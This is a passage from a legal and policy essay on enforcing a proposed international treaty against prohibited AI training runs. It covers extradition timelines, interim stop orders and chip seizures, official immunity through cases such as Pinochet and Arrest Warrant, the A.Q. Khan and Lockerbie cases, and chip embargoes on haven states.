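These times are somewhat optimistic for the developer. Large clusters lose time to breakdowns and to communication between chips, and if the chips ran at a quarter of their top speed, every time would double. The cost would not stop many people. A week on 1,600 chips is about 280,000 chip-hours, which would cost around $840,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. A cluster of that size might also escape notice. According to the draft's commentary, intelligence services can probably find data centres with 10,000 chips, but it is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000.

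Legal procedures take much longer. The right-hand column shows how many runs of 10^24 FLOP the 1,600 chips could complete in the same time.

| Procedure | Time | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on a contested European arrest warrant (normal limit) | 60 days | 8 |
| Submission to prosecutors under the model clause, if no state requests extradition | 90 days | 12 |
| Response to a request for legal assistance | 6 to 24 months | 25 to 100 |
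| Meng Wanzhou's extradition case | Nearly 3 years | 140 |

The European arrest warrant is one of the fastest extradition systems in the world, and it relies on more trust between EU members than parties to an AI treaty would have. Making extradition twice as fast would be worthwhile for other reasons, but it would not stop a training run that takes a week.

Arresting the founder may not stop the run either. The computers will keep running without the founder, and engineers elsewhere can restart them if something fails. To stop the run, someone has to switch off the chips, cut off the customer's access to them, or persuade the engineers to shut it down.

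### Measures before trial

The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a party that discovers a run above the limits to halt and report it. The draft's Executive Council might also be able to disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance, but the technology is not ready. The commentary cites an estimate that secure controls built into chips would take two to five years to develop. Until then, the authorities would have to send someone to the data centre or order its operator to act.

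**Seizing chips and weights.** The Budapest Convention requires parties to let their investigators seize computer systems and make data on them inaccessible. The UN cybercrime convention, which is not yet in force, also covers the seizure of equipment used in a crime. But a data centre may serve thousands of customers, so seizing all its chips would harm people who had done nothing wrong. It would usually be better to isolate the chips running the illegal job, preserve the logs and lock the weights.

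**Suspending cloud access.** A cloud company could suspend a customer for 72 hours on an alert from the treaty's inspectors. The Council of Europe's 2005 convention on laundering and terrorist financing is a good model, because it lets authorities suspend a suspicious transaction while they analyse it, including at a foreign agency's request. If an alert were wrong, 1,600 idle chips would cost about $350,000 at the rental price above. That is low enough to justify acting on fairly weak evidence, provided that the treaty compensates the customer.

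**Freezing assets.** The 1999 convention requires parties to be able to freeze money intended for terrorism, and UN Security Council Resolution 1373 of 2001 told all states to freeze terrorists' funds without delay. Governments are still extending these powers. In October 2026, eight countries and the EU signed a protocol to the 2005 convention to strengthen the confiscation of criminal assets, including crypto-assets (Council of Europe, 2026).

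Asset freezes can easily be unfair. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled one imposed on Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, partly because the EU had not told him the evidence against him or given him a chance to respond. An AI treaty should guarantee a prompt hearing after a freeze and leave the suspect enough money for living costs and a lawyer.

**Bail conditions.** While Meng fought extradition, she lived in her Vancouver house on bail of 10 million Canadian dollars, wearing an electronic ankle tag. Those conditions kept her in the country, but an AI founder under them could still direct a project from home. McKinnon's bail barred him from using internet-connected computers, which is closer to what an AI case needs. Police would find such a ban hard to enforce, because any visitor could lend the founder a phone. If the founder is directing a run that is still in progress, a judge has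 good reason to refuse bail.

A treaty could combine these measures in one article:

1. **Stop order.** Within 24 hours of an alert from the treaty's technical body, a party shall order everyone on its territory who controls or hosts the suspected run to stop it and preserve the evidence.
2. **Suspension.** Cloud companies shall suspend the customer's access to AI chips for 72 hours. A judge may extend the suspension.
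3. **Seizure and freezing.** The party shall secure the chips and weights involved, and freeze funds intended for the run.
4. **Bail.** A court that releases a suspect shall prohibit work on AI training and contact with others involved in the run.
5. **Review.** Anyone affected may have a hearing within seven days. The party shall pay compensation if the alert was wrong.

In the four-state example, the chips are in State C, which has not joined the treaty and can ignore these measures. The stop order can still apply to the engineers in B, who have the passwords and can shut the run down remotely. They may object that obeying would be admitting that they controlled the run, so the treaty should forbid prosecutors from using their compliance as evidence against them. If they refuse, B can arrest them, and A can freeze the company's accounts so that it cannot pay the data centre. However, a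 company that had paid in advance might still finish a seven-day run.

### Deterrence when the harm may come first

Critics of a criminal ban could reasonably object that a prison sentence does little good if the dangerous model already exists by the time of the trial. If the worst fears about superintelligence are right, the model might cause a catastrophe that prevents any trial from taking place.

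The threat of punishment works before the crime, when people decide whether to take part. Suppose a developer expects a 30% chance of conviction and a ten-year sentence, or three years in prison on average. If the developer also sees a 10% chance of a disaster so severe that no court survives to hear the case, the average falls only to 2.7 years. A developer who put the chance of such a disaster at 90% would have a much stronger reason than prison not to start.

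The threat of punishment is weaker against someone who expects to succeed. A founder may believe that superintelligence would bring enough wealth or power to make prosecution impossible, or that humanity will be grateful afterwards. A longer prison sentence will do little to change that person's mind, so the treaty needs ways to stop the training run as well as punish those responsible.

The founder also needs other people's help. The training run may last only a week, but hiring staff, preparing data, raising money and obtaining chips will probably take months. Most of those who help have far less to gain than the founder and may well worry about arrest. If the treaty covers attempts and financing, the police can also act before the run starts.

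Competition law suggests a way to use that worry. In the United States, the first company to report an illegal price-fixing cartel can escape prosecution, which gives every member a reason to confess before the others do. An AI treaty could offer immunity to the first participant who reports a run while there is still time to stop it. All parties would have to honour the immunity, or an engineer who reported the project in B could be arrested on a later trip to D.

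## Suspects who work for a government

Suppose State C, which has not joined the treaty, hires the founder to run a national AI laboratory. A year later the founder flies to State D for a conference. State D has made prohibited training a crime, its courts have jurisdiction, and it may have good evidence. But the founder now works for a foreign government, and international law restricts one state's power to try another state's officials.

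There are two kinds of immunity. Personal immunity protects a few leaders, mainly heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers. While they are in office, no other country may arrest or try them for anything, including private acts and acts from before they took the job. Functional immunity protects officials of any rank, but only for what they do on the state's behalf. It continues after they leave their posts, because the law treats the act as the state's own. A laboratory director would not have functional immunity for stealing from a shop in D, but might have it for training a model on government orders.

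### The Arrest Warrant case

In April 2000 a Belgian judge issued an arrest warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, then foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, over speeches that had allegedly incited attacks on Tutsis. Belgian law let Belgian courts try war crimes and crimes against humanity committed anywhere, and expressly set aside official immunity. Congo sued Belgium over the warrant.

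In *Arrest Warrant of 11 April 2000* (2002), the International Court of Justice held by thirteen votes to three that Belgium had violated the immunity of Yerodia, a serving foreign minister, by issuing a warrant for his arrest and circulating it abroad, although nobody had arrested him. The judges examined state practice and found no exception for war crimes or crimes against humanity that applied to a serving foreign minister.

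The judges also held that extradite-or-prosecute treaties oblige states to extend their jurisdiction but do not affect immunities under customary law. So an AI treaty that copied the hijacking convention would not allow D to detain C's visiting foreign minister. Even circulating an arrest notice for the minister could be unlawful.

The judgment listed four ways a foreign minister can still face trial. The minister's own country can prosecute or waive the immunity. Some international courts can also try the minister. Another country's courts can try a former minister for acts committed before or after the term of office, and for private acts committed during it. The first two depend on the government that probably ordered the work, so they may be available only after a change of power. Chad, for example, waived Hissène Habré's immunity in 2002, twelve years after his overthrow.

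The list of acts that another country's courts could try did not include official acts during the term of office. Three years earlier, British judges had faced the question of whether a foreign court could try such acts.

### Pinochet in London

Augusto Pinochet seized power in Chile in 1973 and ruled until 1990. His security forces killed more than 3,000 people and tortured tens of thousands. In October 1998, while he was recovering from back surgery in a London clinic, British police arrested him at the request of a Spanish judge, Baltasar Garzón.

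The High Court held that a former head of state was immune. In November the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, disagreed by three votes to two. According to the International Crimes Database, the Lords set that decision aside in December because of an appearance of bias. One of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, had links to Amnesty International, which had taken part in the case.

In the House of Lords' *Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis and Others, Ex Parte Pinochet* (1999), seven judges reheard the case and ruled six to one that Pinochet had no immunity for torture. But the ruling covered only acts after 8 December 1988, when the torture convention took effect for Britain. Chile and Spain were already parties. Most of the alleged crimes dated from the 1970s, so this limit excluded most of the charges. Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who gave the leading opinion, also held that Pinochet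 remained immune for murder. Garzón responded by sending details of dozens more torture cases from the last years of the dictatorship.

A magistrate approved Pinochet's extradition in October 1999. Doctors then concluded that strokes had left him unfit for trial. In March 2000 the Home Secretary, Jack Straw, let him go home. British prosecutors considered trying him in Britain but decided that he was unfit for trial there too. Chilean courts later removed his domestic immunity and indicted him, but he died in 2006 without a conviction.

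### Why torture was special

The torture convention covers pain only when a public official, or someone else acting in an official capacity, inflicts it or agrees to it. Functional immunity for all official acts would therefore protect nearly every torturer the convention was meant to reach. A state holding a foreign torturer could then prosecute only if the torturer's own government agreed. Most of the judges in Pinochet's case concluded that states could not have meant to create such a useless duty, and must have given up functional immunity for torture when they joined the convention.

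Lord Goff dissented. He thought that states give up immunity only in express words, and the convention contains none. He argued that the negotiators would surely have discussed such an important change if they had intended it.

Even the majority's reasoning would not remove officials' immunity for illegal AI training. Anyone with enough chips can illegally train a model above the limit, and most suspects would be private developers. A clause that left officials immune would still cover those developers, so a judge would have no reason to infer that governments had given up the immunity. Pinochet kept his immunity for murder, which is also a crime that anyone can commit. An AI treaty would have to remove functional immunity expressly.

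The wording needs care because a rule that officials can be held responsible for a crime does not settle whether a foreign court may try them. The Genocide Convention has such a rule, requiring states to punish "constitutionally responsible rulers, public officials or private individuals". *Responsibility Affirmed, Trial Deferred* (Dere, 2026) describes how the statute of the new tribunal for the crime of aggression against Ukraine separates the two questions. One article provides that official position does not relieve anyone of responsibility, but another preserves the immunity of serving leaders, so their trials have to wait.

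No wording in a treaty can remove the immunity of officials whose state has not joined it, because the immunity belongs to the state. Pinochet lost his immunity only for acts committed after Chile, Spain and Britain had all joined the Torture Convention. If C has never joined the AI treaty, the founder can still claim functional immunity for work done as head of C's laboratory, but not for the original training run, which was private.

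### The exclusion of armed forces

Some governments will want the treaty to exclude their armed forces altogether. Governments wrote exclusions for armed forces into the 1997 convention on terrorist bombings and the 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism. Both exclude what armed forces do during an armed conflict where the laws of war govern it, and what a state's military forces do in their official duties as far as other rules of international law govern it. A pilot who bombs a building on orders therefore falls outside the 1997 convention but may still be tried for a war crime.

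"Military forces" includes people who support the armed forces under their "formal command, control and responsibility". A defence contractor's staff usually work under a commercial contract rather than military command, so an AI treaty that copied this definition would still cover them. But a government could exempt them by placing their laboratory under military command.

The exclusion also fits AI poorly. The drafters of the two conventions could leave soldiers out because another body of law already covered them. No comparable rules govern how an army trains AI models, so a court might conclude that the exclusion exempted either all military AI training or none of it. An AI treaty would do better to omit the exclusion, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. If powerful states insisted on an exemption, the treaty could limit it to military projects that they had declared to its inspectors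 and that stayed within agreed limits.

### The International Law Commission's list

The International Law Commission has been working on officials' immunity since 2007 and adopted a full set of 17 draft articles on 15 May (International Law Commission, *Daily Bulletin*, 2026). Article 6 removes functional immunity for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, apartheid, torture and enforced disappearance. The Commission added aggression, slavery and the slave trade to this list during its final revision. Personal immunity still applies to all of these crimes.

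The Commission normally works by consensus but had to vote on this article. Fedorov, Santalova and Buyankin reported in *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission* that the vote was 23 in favour and four against, with three abstentions, compared with 21 in favour, eight against and one abstention in 2017.

Illegal AI training is not on the list and is unlikely to be added. Völkerrechtsblog's *Of Continuous Controversies and Unfinished Tasks* (2026) notes that the Commission had declined to add offences such as terrorism and human trafficking, mostly because it saw them as transnational crimes rather than crimes under international law in the strict sense. An AI offence would also be a transnational crime. The Commission also dropped an exception for corruption that a previous rapporteur had proposed.

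States are divided even over whether immunity has exceptions for atrocities. The rapporteur's second report, published by the United Nations in 2025, names five states that regard the exceptions as existing customary law: Austria, Chile, the Czech Republic, Lithuania and Spain. Four others take that view at least for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. The Lieber Institute's *ILC Draft Articles on Immunity of State Officials* (2026) lists seven states on the other side: Brazil, Israel, Japan, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Saudi Arabia warned that disagreement over the crimes could lead to arbitrary accusations against foreign officials. Singapore and Vietnam thought there was too little state practice to support the exceptions.

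Russia has gone furthest in rejecting exceptions to officials' immunity. In October 2026 Maxim Musikhin, the head of the foreign ministry's legal department, told a UN committee that the court rulings cited for the exceptions violated international law and had not created a new rule. He also cited a declaration with China under which violations of immunity justify countermeasures, the Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported. A Russia–Africa declaration the same month also backed officials' immunity, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti.

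These objections are discouraging for an AI treaty because the objectors include some of the states with the most advanced AI industries. But most of the objections are to imposing exceptions on states that have not accepted them. Musikhin said that willing states were free to agree on new rules among themselves, as the parties to an AI treaty would.

The Commission's procedural safeguards could make such an agreement easier to accept. Fife (2026), in *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction*, explained that a state that detains a foreign official must immediately tell the official's government. The articles also let that state transfer the case to the official's own country. It then suspends its own proceedings and may resume them if the official's country does not act. An AI treaty could copy this procedure and add a deadline, because the official's government may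 have ordered the illegal training itself.

### The A.Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, obtained designs for uranium centrifuges while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. From the 1980s his network sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Like an AI project, the work depended on rare skills and specialised equipment, and the network spread it over several countries.

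The network began to collapse in October 2003, when investigators found centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and said he had acted without his government's authority. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan kept him under house arrest for several years but refused to let foreign investigators question him. He died in 2021 without standing trial in Pakistan.

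Several of his associates did face prosecution, and these were the main outcomes:

| Suspect | Country | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gotthard Lerch | Germany | Five years in 2008, with no further time in prison expected |
| Gerhard Wisser | South Africa | 18 years in 2007, suspended |
| Daniel Geiges | South Africa | 13 years in 2008, suspended |
| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | Two years in 2012, suspended |
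| Urs Tinner | Switzerland | 50 months in 2012, with no return to prison |
| Marco Tinner | Switzerland | 41 months in 2012, with no return to prison |

The first trial of Lerch, a German engineer, collapsed in 2006 after the court found that the government had withheld documents, as DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia* recounted. At the second, Malaysia would not let Khan's deputy travel to Germany to testify and sent a written statement instead. The court could not use it because German law entitles defendants to cross-examine their accusers. Time reported that South Africa also refused to send two witnesses, and that prosecutors dropped serious charges partly because American and British intelligence were reluctant to share information. Lerch eventually confessed, but the Arms Control Association noted that the German authorities could not show that he knowingly took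 part in Libya's weapons programme.

The two South African cases ended in plea agreements. Geiges, a Swiss engineer, was seriously ill with cancer and agreed to testify in other proceedings, according to Expatica (2008).

In Switzerland, Friedrich Tinner and his sons supplied the network but also worked for the CIA. The Swiss government destroyed many of the case files in 2007, citing the danger that the weapon designs in them would spread. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Closing the Tinners Swiss Criminal Case* argued that the Tinners' plea bargain particularly benefited the United States because it kept evidence out of open court. Swissinfo's *Tinner family avoids jail* reported that the sons had already spent long enough in detention to go free.

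None of these associates, who were private businesspeople, avoided conviction through immunity. Three countries convicted them under ordinary laws on nuclear technology and weapons exports. Their light sentences had more to do with illness, cooperation and governments' refusal to release witnesses or secrets than with immunity. Governments would probably also withhold evidence in any AI trial that involved a state programme.

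Pakistan had no treaty duty to extradite or prosecute Khan for selling centrifuge technology. A party in the same position under an AI treaty would have that duty, so the treaty should state clearly that a pardon before trial does not satisfy it.

### Contractors and laboratories with state backing

Many advanced AI projects will fall between a private company and a government laboratory. The Commission's draft definition of a state official covers anyone who represents the state or exercises state functions. Fife reported that the drafting committee discussed whether this was too broad and considered covering only people who do both, but kept the wording. A company that trains a model for a defence ministry could argue that its engineers exercise a state function.

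Under the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a private group's conduct counts as the state's if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the law gives it governmental authority. Cheap electricity, a subsidy or an encouraging speech from a minister would not be enough. This is a test of state responsibility, not individual immunity, but a court deciding on immunity would probably find it useful.

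One civil case suggests that judges may be sceptical of contractors who claim immunity. WhatsApp sued the Israeli spyware company NSO Group in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 users. NSO claimed immunity because its customers were foreign governments. An American appeals court ruled in 2021 that a private company was not entitled to a foreign state's immunity. That ruling does not settle how a criminal court would treat an individual engineer.

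Governments can also try to create immunity by giving a suspect an official title. Police in Cape Verde arrested the Colombian businessman Alex Saab in 2020 when his plane stopped to refuel. Venezuela insisted that he was its special envoy, but Cape Verde extradited him to the United States, where a judge rejected his claim to diplomatic immunity in 2022. He returned to Venezuela in a prisoner exchange the next year. A diplomatic passport from C would not by itself give the founder immunity in D. Diplomats have immunity in the country that has accepted them and on the way to and from their posts, and D could refuse to accept the founder.

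In a 2008 case between Djibouti and France, the International Court of Justice said that a state claiming functional immunity for an official assumes responsibility for the official's act. The Commission's drafting committee considered adding this to the Commission's articles but decided that the question needed more study. If a party to an AI treaty claimed immunity for an engineer, the claim would amount to admitting that the party had broken the ban itself. Such an admission would do much less harm to C, which never promised to observe the ban.

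A drafter could deal with the parties' own officials and contractors as follows:

1. **Official position.** Neither an official position nor a government's order is a defence to a covered offence, though a court may take an order into account when sentencing.
2. **Functional immunity.** Each party waives functional immunity for covered offences in the courts of all other parties, including for former leaders and for contractors.
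3. **Serving leaders.** The personal immunity of a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister remains. The deadlines for extradition or submission pause until that person leaves office.
4. **Armed forces.** The treaty applies to military projects as it does to civilian ones.
5. **Pardons.** A pardon or amnesty granted before trial does not satisfy the duty to submit the case to prosecutors, and does not bind other parties.

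Governments with military AI projects would resist the second and fourth articles most. They might accept the waiver more readily if it came with the Commission's safeguards, including a chance to try their own officials first.

With these articles in force, D's position would depend on whom the suspect worked for:

| Suspect | Employed or backed by a party | Employed or backed by a non-party |
|---|---|---|
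| Serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister | Only after leaving office | Not while in office, and probably not afterwards for official acts |
| Engineer in a state laboratory | Yes | Probably not |
| Engineer at a company under government contract | Yes | Uncertain |
| Engineer at a private laboratory with subsidies | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means only that immunity would not prevent a trial. D might still hesitate to arrest an engineer whose government could retaliate, as China did after Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou.

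The obligation would therefore cover contractors working for parties and staff of private laboratories, even laboratories that a government encouraged and helped to fund. It would be weakest against a laboratory run by a non-party's government. The laboratory's engineers could probably travel through D without facing trial for their official work, so the parties would have to put pressure on that government.

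## Putting pressure on a state that does neither

State C will not extradite the engineers in its national laboratory, and it will not prosecute them for work that it ordered. A party to the treaty could do much the same by ignoring the treaty's deadlines. In either case, other states have to deal with the government instead of the suspect. States have done this several times over terrorism, most famously after the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103.

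### The Lockerbie case

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. In November 1991 American and Scottish prosecutors charged two Libyans, Abdelbaset al-Megrahi and Lamin Khalifa Fhimah. The American and British governments demanded that Libya surrender both men, disclose what it knew and pay compensation.

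Libya refused, and it had a good legal argument. All three states had joined the Montreal Convention of 1971, which covers bombings and other attacks on civil aircraft and copies the Hague formula. Quimbee's *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* summarises the argument that the convention left extradition to the law of the requested state, and that Libyan law did not require Libya to hand over its own citizens. Libya said one of its judges was already investigating the two men, and it asked Britain and the United States for their evidence, but both refused to provide it.

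The two governments took the matter to the UN Security Council. In January 1992 the Council urged Libya to respond fully to their requests. Libya sued both governments at the International Court of Justice on 3 March and asked for an interim order protecting its right to handle the case itself. On 31 March, three days after the hearings ended, the Council adopted *Resolution 748 (1992)*, with five of its fifteen members abstaining. The binding resolution required every state to stop flights to and from Libya, end arms sales and reduce the number of Libyan diplomats it hosted.

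States had until 15 April to comply. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 945/92* (1992), which put the trade measures into European law, is dated 14 April. On the same day, the International Court of Justice's *Lockerbie (Libyan Arab Jamahiriya v. United Kingdom)* (1992) rejected Libya's request by eleven votes to five. The judges reasoned that UN members must carry out the Security Council's decisions, and that under Article 103 of the UN Charter this duty prevails over any other treaty. They did not find that Libya had misread the Montreal Convention, but they would not protect any right it had to try its own citizens while the resolution stood.

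In November 1993 the Council added a freeze on Libyan government money abroad and a ban on some oil equipment. It exempted income from new sales of oil, which several European countries depended on. The sanctions hurt Libya, but it did not hand over the suspects for more than five years.

Robert Black, a Scottish law professor, had proposed a trial under Scottish law in the Netherlands in 1994. Libya accepted the idea, but Britain and the United States did not until August 1998. By then support for the sanctions was weakening. African leaders had announced that their countries would stop observing them unless the two governments agreed to a trial in a neutral place. Libya handed over both men on 5 April 1999, and the Council suspended the sanctions that day.

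Three Scottish judges sat without a jury at Camp Zeist, a former air base. On 31 January 2001 they convicted Megrahi of murder, sentenced him to life in prison and acquitted Fhimah. Megrahi lost an appeal in 2002. Scotland released him in 2009 because he had terminal cancer, and he died in Libya in 2012. A commission that reviews possible miscarriages of justice twice sent his conviction back to the appeal court, which upheld it again in 2021.

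In 2003, Libya accepted responsibility for the actions of its officials and agreed to pay up to $10 million for each victim. The Council then lifted the sanctions permanently, and Libya dropped its lawsuits. The Court had ruled in 1998 that it could hear them, but they ended before it decided whether Libya had been right about the convention.

### The American prosecution

In December 2020 the United States charged a third Libyan, the former intelligence officer Abu Agila Mas'ud, with making the bomb. Armed men took him from his home in Tripoli in November 2022, and he has been in US custody since the following month (BBC News' *Trial of Libyan accused of Lockerbie bombing delayed again*). Libya and the United States have no extradition treaty. The defence has filed a motion challenging his transfer as an illegal rendition, and the US government opposes the motion (US Department of Justice's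 *PanAm 103 Case Information*).

Much of the case rests on a confession that Mas'ud allegedly made to a Libyan police officer in 2012, according to FBC News. *Lockerbie bombing suspect's confession hangs in the balance amid claims of duress* (Combs, 2026) reported on a February hearing about whether the jury could hear the confession. In August, lawyers were still filing arguments about it and about whether records from foreign governments were admissible.

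The trial date has moved from May 2025 to April 2026 and then to 26 August. Days before the August date, evidence emerged that neither side had known about (Arab News' *Lockerbie families face another agonizing wait as final suspect’s trial is delayed* (2026)). The judge is now considering starting jury selection on 19 January 2027 and expects the trial to last about two months (ABC News' *US judge eyes January trial date for Libyan man* (2026)). Mas'ud, who is in his mid-seventies, has pleaded not guilty.

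### A state that may be an accomplice

The Hague formula assumes that the custodial state has no stake in the crime. That was reasonable for most hijackings, where the custodial state was just where the aircraft landed. Senegal delayed Hissène Habré's trial for years, but it had played no part in his crimes in Chad. Libya's position was different. Prosecutors believed that its intelligence service had planned the Lockerbie bombing, and the judges at Camp Zeist later agreed that the plot was Libyan.

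Under the formula, such a state would investigate itself. It would choose the prosecutor and decide whether the evidence was good enough. It could also ask the other side for its files, which would show its agents which witnesses had talked. The Montreal Convention required parties to help each other with evidence and made no exception for this situation. Britain and the United States were therefore probably right not to trust Libya with the prosecution, though Libya had the stronger case under the treaty.

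No one can know whether a Libyan trial would have been a sham, because none was allowed. But the surrender also involved a concession. Before Libya agreed, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan passed on assurances that the trial would not be used to undermine the Libyan government. Prosecutors at Camp Zeist prosecuted two men and left open who had given them their orders.

France tried another approach after a bomb destroyed a French airliner over Niger in 1989. In March 1999, a Paris court convicted six Libyans in their absence. The verdict put the evidence on record and restricted where the six could travel, but none of them went to prison.

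This problem will arise often under an AI treaty if governments run their own laboratories. Suppose State B's defence ministry secretly pays for an illegal training run, and one of the engineers is at home in B when inspectors discover it. B's prosecutors work for the same government. If the inspectors find credible evidence that the government ordered or knowingly supported the work, the treaty could remove B's option of a domestic trial and require it to surrender the engineer to another party or to a hybrid court. States that refuse to extradite their citizens might accept the hybrid court, as Libya eventually accepted a trial at Camp Zeist.

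The Security Council is a less reliable fallback for AI than it was for Lockerbie. No permanent member wanted to protect Libya enough to use its veto. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, can both veto sanctions. Sanctions like those on Libya could work against a small haven state with no powerful ally.

### The Bonn Declaration

Governments can also put pressure on a haven state without the Security Council. At a summit in Bonn in July 1978, the G7 leaders agreed that if a country refused to extradite or prosecute hijackers, or kept the aircraft, their governments would stop all flights to that country and start action to halt flights from it and by its airlines. The declaration was not a treaty, and it applied to any country, whether or not it had joined the hijacking convention.

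Afghanistan was the first real target. In March 1981 hijackers took a Pakistani airliner to Kabul, killed a passenger there and flew on to Damascus. Pakistan freed more than fifty prisoners to end the hijacking. At their summit in Ottawa that July, the seven leaders accused Afghanistan of breaching the hijacking convention, which it had joined, by giving the hijackers refuge.

Stopping the flights was slow. Only Britain, France and West Germany had air links with Afghanistan, and each was bound by an aviation agreement that required a year's notice to end. They gave notice in late 1981, so the flights stopped in late 1982, about twenty months after the hijacking. Stopping them also put little pressure on a government that depended on the Soviet Union.

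South Africa was easier to persuade. In November 1981, a group of mercenaries fled a failed coup in the Seychelles by hijacking an Air India aircraft to Durban. South Africa released 39 of them without charge. After Western governments protested and pointed to the Bonn Declaration, it charged the whole group with hijacking in January, and a court later convicted most of them. Other considerations may have influenced South Africa, but it had far more to lose from a flight ban than Afghanistan did.

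A similar declaration on AI chips would have the advantage that a few countries host the key suppliers, whereas the seven governments in Bonn did not control all the routes into Kabul. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that many steps in producing advanced AI chips involve only one to three companies, while export-controlled nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. The key chip companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Those five could impose much of a chip embargo before a wider treaty existed. They should check their existing contracts and trade agreements first, so that a notice period does not give a haven state a year to stock up.

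### Ukraine v. Russia

Suing a haven state is even slower, and the results can be modest. In January 2017 Ukraine sued Russia at the International Court of Justice under the 1999 convention on terrorist financing. It accused Russia of failing to stop people from funding armed groups in eastern Ukraine, including the group Ukraine blamed for shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014.

The judges narrowed the case twice. In 2019 they held that the convention covers a state's duty to act against individuals who finance terrorism, including officials, but not the state's own financing of it. In their final judgment of 31 January 2024, they held that "funds" means money and other financial assets. This excluded weapons and training camps, so supplying the missile that destroyed the airliner fell outside the convention.

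Ukraine won on one point. By thirteen votes to two, the judges held that Russia had broken its duty to investigate suspected fundraisers after Ukraine sent it their names and details of some of their bank accounts. The judges rejected Ukraine's claim under the convention's extradite-or-prosecute clause because a state has to submit a case to its prosecutors only when there is enough evidence for a prosecution, and in their view Ukraine had not supplied it. They did not order Russia to pay compensation.

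This result is a problem for an extradite-or-prosecute clause because a state that fails to investigate may never collect the evidence that would trigger its duty to prosecute. A cursory inquiry can therefore protect it from the more serious charge of failing to prosecute. The deadlines in the model clause proposed for State D would help, because the duty to submit the case begins when D has reason to suspect someone, even if D has not completed an inquiry. An AI treaty should also say that a party may not rely on gaps in the evidence that its own inaction caused.

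The ruling on "funds" shows that judges may read a general word like "financing" narrowly. A state could support an illegal training run without paying anyone, by lending chips, supplying cheap electricity or passing on stolen model weights, so the treaty's list of offences has to name these kinds of support. The treaty also needs a separate rule forbidding states from supporting the work themselves.

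### Pressure on states outside the treaty

Libya, Afghanistan and Russia had all joined the conventions they allegedly broke, but State C has not joined any convention that it would break by hosting the founder.

Only the Security Council could change this. In 2004, soon after A.Q. Khan's network came to light, Resolution 1540 required every state to make it a crime for private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council could likewise require every state to criminalise prohibited AI training. Such a resolution would need the agreement of all five permanent members, who would presumably have joined the treaty already if they were willing to go that far.

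Otherwise the parties can use only *retorsion*, meaning acts that are unfriendly but lawful even against a state that has done nothing illegal. Refusing to sell chips to C is normally retorsion, although a party may have to justify it under the security exception in world trade law. Freezing the assets of C's central bank is harder to defend because state property has immunity from many foreign measures.

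| Measure | How it could affect a haven state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip embargo | Stops it from building or renewing large data centres | Smugglers can move enough chips for a small project |
| Cloud embargo | Stops its developers from renting chips in other countries | Cloud companies must know who their customers really are |
| Visa bans | Inconvenience its ministers and business leaders | They also keep suspects away from states that would arrest them |
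| Asset freezes | Cut off money for laboratories and their backers | Governments tend to exempt whatever they need to buy |
| Access to benefits | Gives it a reason to join | Works only if the benefits are better than what it could build |

Belfield has the most developed plan for a chip embargo. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", a state could import large numbers of the most advanced chips only if an international agency had found that it regulated AI properly. The plan is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that do not accept inspections face restrictions on importing nuclear material. Its targets include what Belfield calls a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. The embargo could become more effective over time, because chips go out of date within a few years and a state cannot keep up by stockpiling old ones.

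How well a chip embargo would work depends on how much computing power a dangerous project needs. Belfield cites a projection that the largest training runs could reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. At the speed assumed earlier, a haven with 1,600 smuggled H100 chips would need about 4,000 years for such a run. An embargo would therefore be very effective at preventing a haven from training the largest models. But the same 1,600 chips could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a week. If better methods make small runs dangerous, the embargo will fail for the same reason that exit controls on large companies do little to stop individual researchers.

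Belfield recognises that an embargo would encourage smuggling and push states to develop their own chips or methods that need fewer chips. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would also divide states into those allowed a dangerous technology and those denied it. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many advanced chips, might resent this. A haven that is already resentful may become more determined to attract the founder.

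That is a good reason to offer incentives as well. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, only parties may own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. In return, parties would share access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and possibly security guarantees. A government that wants AI for its hospitals and civil service could get it by joining, but would have to give up its role as a haven. The offer would be less attractive to a government that wants its own AI industry.

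The parties should aim visa bans at the haven state's ministers and at investors, and leave people wanted for a covered offence free to apply for visas.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes a more optimistic view of non-parties. It argues that if most of the world understood superintelligence as "global suicide", rogue states would have much less reason to build it, because their leaders do not want to die either. This may well be true of a state that accepts the premise, but a government that thinks the danger exaggerated, or expects its own laboratory to stop in time, would see the parties' restraint as a commercial opportunity. Persuasion would have failed with such a government, and the parties would have to apply pressure instead.

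### Whether states already have a duty to prevent AI harm

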